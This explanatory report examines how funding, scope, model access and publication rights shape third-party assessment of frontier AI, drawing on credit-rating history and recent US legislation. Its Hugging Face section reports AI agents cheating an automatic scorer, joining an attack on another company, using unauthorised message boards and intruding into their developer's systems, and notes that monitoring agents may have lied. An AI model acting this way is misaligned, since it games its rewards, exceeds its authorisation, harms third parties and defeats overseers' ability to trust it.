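# Who pays the AI evaluator, and how funding shapes the rigor of third-party assessment

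## How payment can bend an outside assessment

Third-party assessment is the testing, auditing or certification of a product or organisation by a body that is neither its maker nor its buyer. Ships, medical devices, bonds and company accounts all undergo it, and governments and companies are now extending it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes current proposals that include audits of particular uses of AI, private bodies that certify models, assessors who work inside AI companies, and a government office that approves systems before release.

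Outsiders, such as a hospital that buys an AI system or an insurer that covers one, rely on reports and certificates because they cannot see how the developer trained the system or how well its safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that publishing more would help only a little, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. But outsiders usually cannot inspect the assessment either. A strict assessor and a lenient one may issue the same certificate, and the difference comes out only when something fails, if at all.

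Some people who rely on a rating have little reason to question it. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, a theoretical paper, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010; published in the *Journal of Finance*, 2012) study credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a bond is to default. They divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's conflict of interest, and trusting ones, who take the rating at face value. A pension fund manager can have good personal reasons to be trusting. The manager's pay hardly depends on how the bond turns out, and regulation may allow the fund to buy only bonds with good ratings.

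In many of these trades, the assessed party pays for the assessment. This arrangement is called issuer pays, a term from credit rating, where the issuer of a bond pays for the bond's rating. If the assessed party also hires the assessor, it becomes a client the assessor wants to keep, which gives the assessor a reason to please it.

### Five powers over an assessment

Payment is only one of the powers a developer can hold over an assessment, and arguments about independence tend to conflate them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that AI developers largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. A fifth power is control over access to the model.

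The party that pays for an assessment can easily be different from the one that chooses the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a pooled fund whose administrator picks the assessor. Developers also sometimes choose an assessor they don't pay, by inviting in a non-profit funded by philanthropy.

The scope of an assessment is which version of the model, which risks and which parts of the company the assessor examines. A legislature can set the scope instead of the developer, though not always well. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, and the Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

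Developers decide who gets to use their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with assessors who get deep access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, warns that a developer with too much say over the assessor's notes and records could undermine the review.

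Publication is the least visible of the five. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and assessors nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication rights. Outsiders may not even know that an assessment took place. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its member firms carry out third-party assessment "where appropriate".

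A reform can remove one of these powers without changing the other four. An assessor who has never taken money from a developer may still need that developer's permission to test the next model, so calling an assessor "independent" settles little. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord under which AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

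### How a result bends

Certifier shopping and catering are two ways to bend a result that sound alike but need different remedies. In certifier shopping, the client chooses, or moves to, the assessor it expects to give the most favourable result. In catering, the assessor lowers its own standard to win or keep clients. Unlike catering, shopping can happen even when every assessor has perfect integrity.

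A client can also bend an assessment by narrowing its scope, which doesn't require anyone to write anything false. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow brief that leaves out the major risks, tests what the brief covers and reports favourably. Customers then mistake the report for a wider endorsement.

A client can also suppress results it dislikes. This was easy for issuers in the credit rating market, because an agency typically collected its fee only if the issuer let it publish the rating. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, as saying, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." Clarkson added that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired.

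Finally, the assessor may sell advice to the company it assesses. It then judges its own work, and a harsh verdict puts both its advisory and assessment fees at risk. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US Congress barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that several American states plan to license or designate to assess AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, goes further on this point in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's more than one hundred signatories would rule out any other significant business with the developer and any payment that depends on the findings.

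Rules that cover only fees will miss other inducements, such as jobs with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, has a checklist that includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that an evaluator with a job offer from the developer can truthfully answer no. An evaluator who left the developer last month can also truthfully answer no.

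### Honest assessors, inflated results

Suppose three assessors test the same model. None of them cheats. Each result equals the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any single result is right on average. If the developer sees all three and publishes the highest, the published result is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high. (The exact figure is 3 divided by twice the square root of π.)

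The effect on a pass mark is worse than that average suggests. Take a model whose true value lies one standard deviation below the mark, so that it ought to fail:

| Honest results obtained | Average error of the best one, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one is a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | +0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | +0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | +1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | +1.54 | 82% |

The harm comes from readers not knowing how many results the developer collected. If they knew there were three, they could subtract the 0.85.

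The gain from shopping also grows with the size of the assessors' errors. If assessors typically miss the true score by two points on a hundred-point scale, the best of three scores overstates the model's true score by under two points. If they miss by ten, it overstates it by eight and a half. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) makes a similar argument to explain why credit ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain the timing. In the paper's model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, and the issuer may look at several ratings and disclose only the best before auctioning the asset. Agencies agree on simple assets, so shopping brings the issuer almost nothing. Shopping becomes worthwhile once assets are complex enough for honest ratings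 to diverge, and Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that rising complexity triggered it.

AI evaluation looks much more like the complex asset. The methods are immature, and two competent teams could easily differ on whether a model would help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. But their errors may not be independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators with shared networks and similar schools of thought. If assessors make the same mistakes, a developer has less to gain from shopping among them, but they would also miss the same dangers.

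### When leniency pays

Catering needs a different explanation, because here the assessor knows better than it reports. Four quantities are enough. Let *p* be the chance that a strict result loses the client, and *V* the client's value to the assessor in future profit. Let *q* be the chance that a lenient result comes to light, and *C* what exposure would cost in lost business, damages and fines. For an assessor that cares only about money, leniency pays when

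*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

If being strict gives an assessor a 25% chance of losing a client worth $8 million, strictness costs it $2 million on average. If being lenient carries a 5% chance of an exposure that would cost $20 million, leniency costs $1 million on average. The assessor comes out $1 million ahead by being lenient, even though exposure would cost two and a half times what the client is worth. To reverse the result, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 10%, its cost would have to exceed $40 million, or the chance of losing the client would have to fall below 12.5%. If the client were worth $3 million, strictness would cost only $750,000 on average, and the assessor would have no financial reason to be lenient.

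Bolton and colleagues derive a condition of this kind from a model of the rating process itself. An investment is good or bad with equal probability. The agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality, and proposes a rating. The issuer then either pays to have the rating distributed or declines. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency that proposes one is certain to lose the fee, which amounts to setting *p* at one. If the agency sees a bad signal, reports a good one and the investment then defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore gives every investment a good rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation, and reports its signal truthfully when the fee is smaller.

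It follows that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting and when defaults are rare, as in boom times. They also inflate ratings more for large and repeat clients. This should worry anyone planning a market for AI assessment, where a handful of developers would supply most of the work. More competition doesn't solve the problem. In a broad range of cases, two agencies serve the market worse than one because the issuer can take its business to the other.

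The model overstates how well reputation keeps an agency honest, because it assumes that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied. The paper itself calls this assumption somewhat extreme. With AI, the chance of exposure could be much lower. A dangerous AI model may do no visible harm for years, and when harm comes, outsiders would still need the assessor's working papers to tell a lenient judgement from an honest mistake.

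Catering and shopping need different remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay up front, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the motive for catering because the agency keeps the fee either way. It doesn't prevent shopping, because the issuer can still pay two agencies and publish the better rating. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require disclosure of every rating that an issuer solicits. Even then, an issuer can go straight to the agency it expects to be generous. An agency that has already been paid also has less reason to work hard, so they would add oversight of its methods. An upfront fee may not fully remove catering where the client comes back every year, since next year's contract still depends on this year's result.

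### What is supposed to keep assessors honest

Defenders of client payment point to four forces that they say keep assessors honest, including reputation and liability. An assessor exposed for misconduct can lose its reputation and be ruined, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was. Yet the agencies in the model also have reputations to lose, and they still inflate their assessments when the fee is high enough. Liability is a further deterrent, since a court can order an assessor to pay damages, but only if someone who suffered harm can prove the assessor was at fault.

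Supervision deters leniency by creating a chance of exposure. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that designates IVOs should examine a mix of randomly selected assessments, high-stakes ones and those that draw credible complaints. In the worked case above, a back-check (a second party repeating part of the assessment) on slightly more than one file in twenty would be enough to make leniency unprofitable on average. That assumes the back-check always catches leniency and that being caught still costs $20 million, and supervisors may find both hard to achieve.

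Only professional norms can restrain an assessor when nobody is watching, because an assessor may be ashamed to give in to a funder's pressure. Medicine and law have long had codes of conduct. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI evaluation has neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify its practitioners. They also note that bias can unconsciously shape what an expert notices.

Whether the four forces are enough is a question of fact, and ships and medical devices, whose makers or owners pay their own certifiers, are the main places to look for an answer. For AI, the appendix on payment in *Frontier AI Auditing* contains a list of possible payers but no recommendation among them, because so little evidence exists. Four proposals lead the debate:

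- Developers go on hiring and paying their assessors, but only those that hold a public licence.
- Developers pay into a common fund that assigns the assessors, the kind of role that the Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), has in mind for a clearinghouse.
- Assessors take no money from developers and live on other sources, such as philanthropy.
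- Insurers pay, since they lose money if they misjudge the risk of a model they cover.

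## How evaluations of frontier AI models are paid for today

Developers pay for most evaluation of frontier AI by doing it themselves. The best count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and report its test results. The paper traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model.

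That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, a little over two per card. The same few evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. A field this small would show some overlap by chance, but the paper's comparison shows that the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

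The map leaves out anything that developers, funders and evaluators do not disclose. A developer writes its own system card and can omit an outside test whose result it disliked. Funders and evaluators also decide what to reveal about their finances, so a confidential contract would not appear. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month-long investigation.

### Donations and free computing

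METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot take gifts from employees of frontier developers.

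The rule on employees seems fairly new. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated appeal, METR's founder was still open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes listed such gifts among the conflicting incentives to which METR was "definitely not immune". According to the appeal, METR needs so much money because it has to hire people who could work at a frontier developer, where pay keeps rising.

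METR does accept free computing from developers, who let it use their models through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Ordinary customers pay by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and, in three weeks, used up credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. A developer whom METR did not name had supplied the credits free. Such credits cost a developer less than their list price, but an evaluator that stopped receiving them would have to raise the full price from donors.

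The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded in January 2026, has a similar funding policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on an encrypted machine, so that Google could not read the test questions and AVERI could not copy the model. AVERI took no compensation for the work and gave Google a confidential report. Neither side published a safety score, so the public learned only that the testing method worked.

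Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This duty makes it harder for a developer to withdraw access after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill where no such rules apply.

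Philanthropic funding is unsteady and comes from few donors. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small for the task. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned essay, cites Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab whose tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Accounting may explain part of the drop, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. But Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had to draw on its reserves.

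Donors can have interests of their own. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Those groups are in effect lobbying for income for organisations backed by the same donors. Leicht, who wants evaluations to survive as a policy tool, expects opponents of regulation to exploit this.

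### Evaluators that sell their work

Other evaluators, such as Apollo Research, do commercial work for developers. Apollo tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend).

In July 2026 Apollo proposed that outsiders examine whole training runs, because a model might scheme halfway through training and hide it by the end. MINT Research reports that Apollo doubts it could sell this to developers as help with debugging. Developers already look for the faults that hurt their products, and their own engineers are better at finding those. Outsiders are needed to find the faults that developers have least reason to look for. If Apollo is right, a market that depends on what developers will pay for will supply too few of the assessments the public most needs, even if every evaluator is honest.

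A commercial arrangement can let the client decide whether to disclose the results. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presents this as a saving for the government, which would not have to build its own testing centre. Developers could have Scale test their models and then "choose whether to share the results" with the institute, so they could withhold poor ones. Scale also sells training data to developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company.

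### Evaluators that governments fund

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Neither relies on fees from the companies whose models it tests. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US institute in 2024.

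CAISI and the British institute both still depend on developers for access to models, which a budget cannot buy. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past them. CAISI gets this access by agreement, and the British institute likewise has no legal power to demand a model.

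Public funding also makes an evaluator answerable to the government. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government and assigned it to help companies with research and best practices as well as test their models. An agency with both roles can want to keep companies cooperative even if they don't fund it.

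### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of them accidentally impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were behind the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nine days later it agreed to an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

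METR took no payment but accepted free credits for an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, so the credits come to roughly $22,000 per person per day, surely far more than their salaries. The evidence included about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents read most of it.

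The gift also determined which tool METR used: GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased research model had run nearly all the others. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out this overlap, which METR openly acknowledges. METR's reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were studying, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. A cash gift might not have solved the problem, because using a competitor's model would have required OpenAI to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

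OpenAI set the dates of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded its agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and how they reasoned. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the behaviour. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were.

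Within those limits OpenAI was generous. METR had planned for two days on site, and OpenAI invited it back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. But OpenAI could strike any non-public information from the published report except a description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses.

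METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a "third-party assessment" that informed OpenAI's own analysis. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one user of the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

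### FrontierMath

In the FrontierMath case, the money paid for the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

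Few people noticed the line until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor wrote on LessWrong that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

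A developer that holds the questions and answers could train its model on them. OpenAI had promised not to, but only verbally. A developer could also benefit without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the one that scores highest. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work. It set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, and it now states on the benchmark's page what OpenAI owns and can see. It also ran the test itself when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and measured a score of about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December result is weak evidence of foul play, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had probably also used more computing power per problem and an earlier version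 of the problem set. But without Epoch's run, the public would have had only the score announced by OpenAI, which paid for the test.

### What evaluators disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1 in December 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluations described as independent. Its checklist is hard to use for judging financial dependence because the contracts are confidential. For example, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* applied AEF-1 to a group of evaluation projects without access to the contract terms, and had to infer the projects' independence from outward signs.

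Ordinary evaluation reports disclose even less. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every report state who the auditors were, what resources they had and how they protected the integrity of the process. The paper reviewed 20 reports on frontier systems and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had.

The cases above suggest that a useful disclosure would cover credits and ownership of the test questions as well as payments. A statement that METR "received no payment" for its inquiry would have been true but would have left out $400,000 in credits. For FrontierMath, readers needed to know who owned the questions as well as who paid for them. METR's policy is to disclose in each report any conflict it could not remove, and its footnote on Hugging Face discloses more than most checklists would require.

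### Has funding changed a result?

No study has shown that funding changed the result of a frontier AI evaluation, and the data for such a study barely exist. Researchers would need evaluators with different funders to test the same version of a model for the same risk and publish the results. The roughly 166 outside evaluations in the ICML map cover many models and risks, and developers chose which ones to cite.

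The closest thing to evidence comes from METR, an evaluator that takes no money from developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR admits that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies affected how it worked. It let them drop out silently, contested relatively few redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its findings. These concessions are modest and seem to come more from its need for access and cooperation than from its need for funds.

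Some evaluators have also criticized companies they have ties to. In May 2026, while receiving free tokens from Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. SaferAI grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* it has also lowered the company's score more than once. These few criticisms do not rule out influence, because nobody knows how harsh the evaluators would have been with other funders.

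Influence could also lead evaluators to exaggerate danger. Leicht argues that frightening findings do well in the press and on social media, which encourages evaluators to choose tests that might produce them. Developers can benefit from such findings too, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. A study of funding would therefore have to look for exaggeration as well as leniency.

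## The case for developers hiring licensed assessors

Most outside evaluators of frontier AI are unlicensed, and no supervisory body checks their reports for careless work. Under one proposal, developers would remain free to choose and pay their assessors, but a public body would license the assessors, police their conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those that did bad work. Supporters think these controls matter more than who pays.

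### Competition under licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would require AI companies to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice. It would license only regulators that could meet goals it set, such as a ceiling on accidents, and would leave the methods to them.

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposes voluntary oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose to be certified by a licensed private body would, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If a certifier loses its licence, its certificates may no longer provide that protection, so a prudent developer has some reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

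The nonprofit Fathom has brought the idea into legislation. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the California bill that created a legal category of independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's model, several IVOs compete and must all meet one public standard. Fathom praises the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, for letting IVOs improve their methods while allowing the government to revoke the licence of any IVO whose work "does not hold up in the field".

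Competition should help most with staffing. A firm that charges developers can match developers' salaries more easily than a government agency can, and developers can afford the fees. The Illinois audit law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of them only about 1% of revenue.

A private assessor can also change its tests as soon as a new kind of failure appears, while a legislature may take years to revise a testing rule. One supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that IVOs make oversight "adaptive in a way static rules never could". If developers choose their assessors, they can drop one that is slow, incompetent or careless with secrets.

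Having developers hire licensed assessors saves taxpayers less than it seems to, because the government still has to supervise the assessors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that the state's registry of AI auditors alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the plan, though registration fees could cover some of that. By comparison, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the whole US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

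### How much a licence deters

A licence raises the price of leniency, since an assessor that loses it loses every client at once. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a strict result carries a 25% chance of losing the client and a lenient one a 5% chance of exposure. Suppose also that exposure always ends in revocation, and that the assessor has *n* clients of equal value *V*. Leniency towards one of them then pays when

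*p* × *V* > *q* × *n* × *V*

The value of a client cancels out, leaving *p* > *q* × *n*. With these numbers, leniency benefits an assessor with fewer than five clients and hurts one with more.

That is a problem in frontier AI, where there are few clients. If three IVOs shared six developers equally, each would have two clients, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 12.5% before strictness was worthwhile. With fewer IVOs, each would have more clients, but a government might then hesitate to close one. Large accounting firms would have more to lose because they have many other clients, but only if a scandal in their AI work damaged the rest of their business.

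Revoking a license also depends on somebody noticing bad work. Hadfield and Clark's scheme suits harms that happen often enough to measure, such as car accidents. A licensing body can't wait for a catastrophe to learn which AI assessors were careless, so it would have to inspect their work.

### What the states have enacted

Illinois has the strongest audit mandate. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The version the state Senate passed lets the developer pay the auditor, but no part of the fee may depend on the result. It also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

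The same text requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, even if the findings are unwelcome. The report must list the staff who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

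The audit clause lets the developer choose the auditor and doesn't require the auditor to be licensed. It also has no explicit rule on whether the auditor may sell the developer advice. Shares are plainly a "financial interest", but a court might have to decide whether a large consulting contract is one too.

California has done nearly the reverse, creating controls on assessors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

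The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to accept money from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that tie the fee to the result. The reference to market rates should stop a developer from buying goodwill by overpaying, though a market with six or so buyers may not have an obvious going rate. IVOs must also be independent of the client in their operations and management, and report relevant changes in their funding each year.

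California offers developers little in return for using an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can take an audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Ball proposed much stronger protection. Developers may still want an assessment to reassure customers, but those with the most serious problems to conceal can decline one.

The second California law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the enacted version, which forbids auditors from taking work if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry and refer their cases to the attorney general.

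Legislators weakened the limits on auditors working for their clients before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit. A broader clause on conflicts of interest might still disqualify a recent employee, but an auditor can apply for a job with the client the day after signing the report.

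Other states are moving more slowly. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme, and Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts a Virginia bill in early 2027.

### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed IVOs into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. BillTrack50's summary describes two levels of assessment. Large developers would undergo annual audits of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Licensed IVOs would also continually judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks do enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

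The second level requires much more of an assessor. A developer can pass an annual audit by following a weak framework perfectly, whereas an IVO would have to report that the framework was weak. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that IVO licences would carry conflict-of-interest rules and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether the market has enough capacity.

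*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and kept the IVOs. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden state safeguards, a feature that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

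Two rival proposals show that Congress is far from agreement, and none of the three has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on IVOs, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously backed a federal mandate of this kind. A developer might want an outside audit because it is confident in its safety work and wants confirmation, or because it would rather face an assessor it hires than a government inspector.

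The White House accord of 29 September is about to create demand for auditors before anyone has licensed them. On 3 December its six corporate signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must also set up an internal team to monitor its models.

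The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies have four weeks to choose auditors, and that period ends more than a year before California has to finish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing bodies may later find that these first auditors already have close commercial ties to the developers.

### Financial audit after Enron

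Supporters of licensed assessors often point to company audits, where the client still pays the auditor. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron, as proof that a single case can destroy an auditor. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

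Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but an audit committee of independent directors, instead of the executives who prepare the accounts, now hires them. The act also bars auditors from selling audit clients other services such as bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial computer systems. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

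The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits and go through the working papers. A levy on listed companies provides most of the PCAOB's funding, so no auditor decides whether to pay its own inspector.

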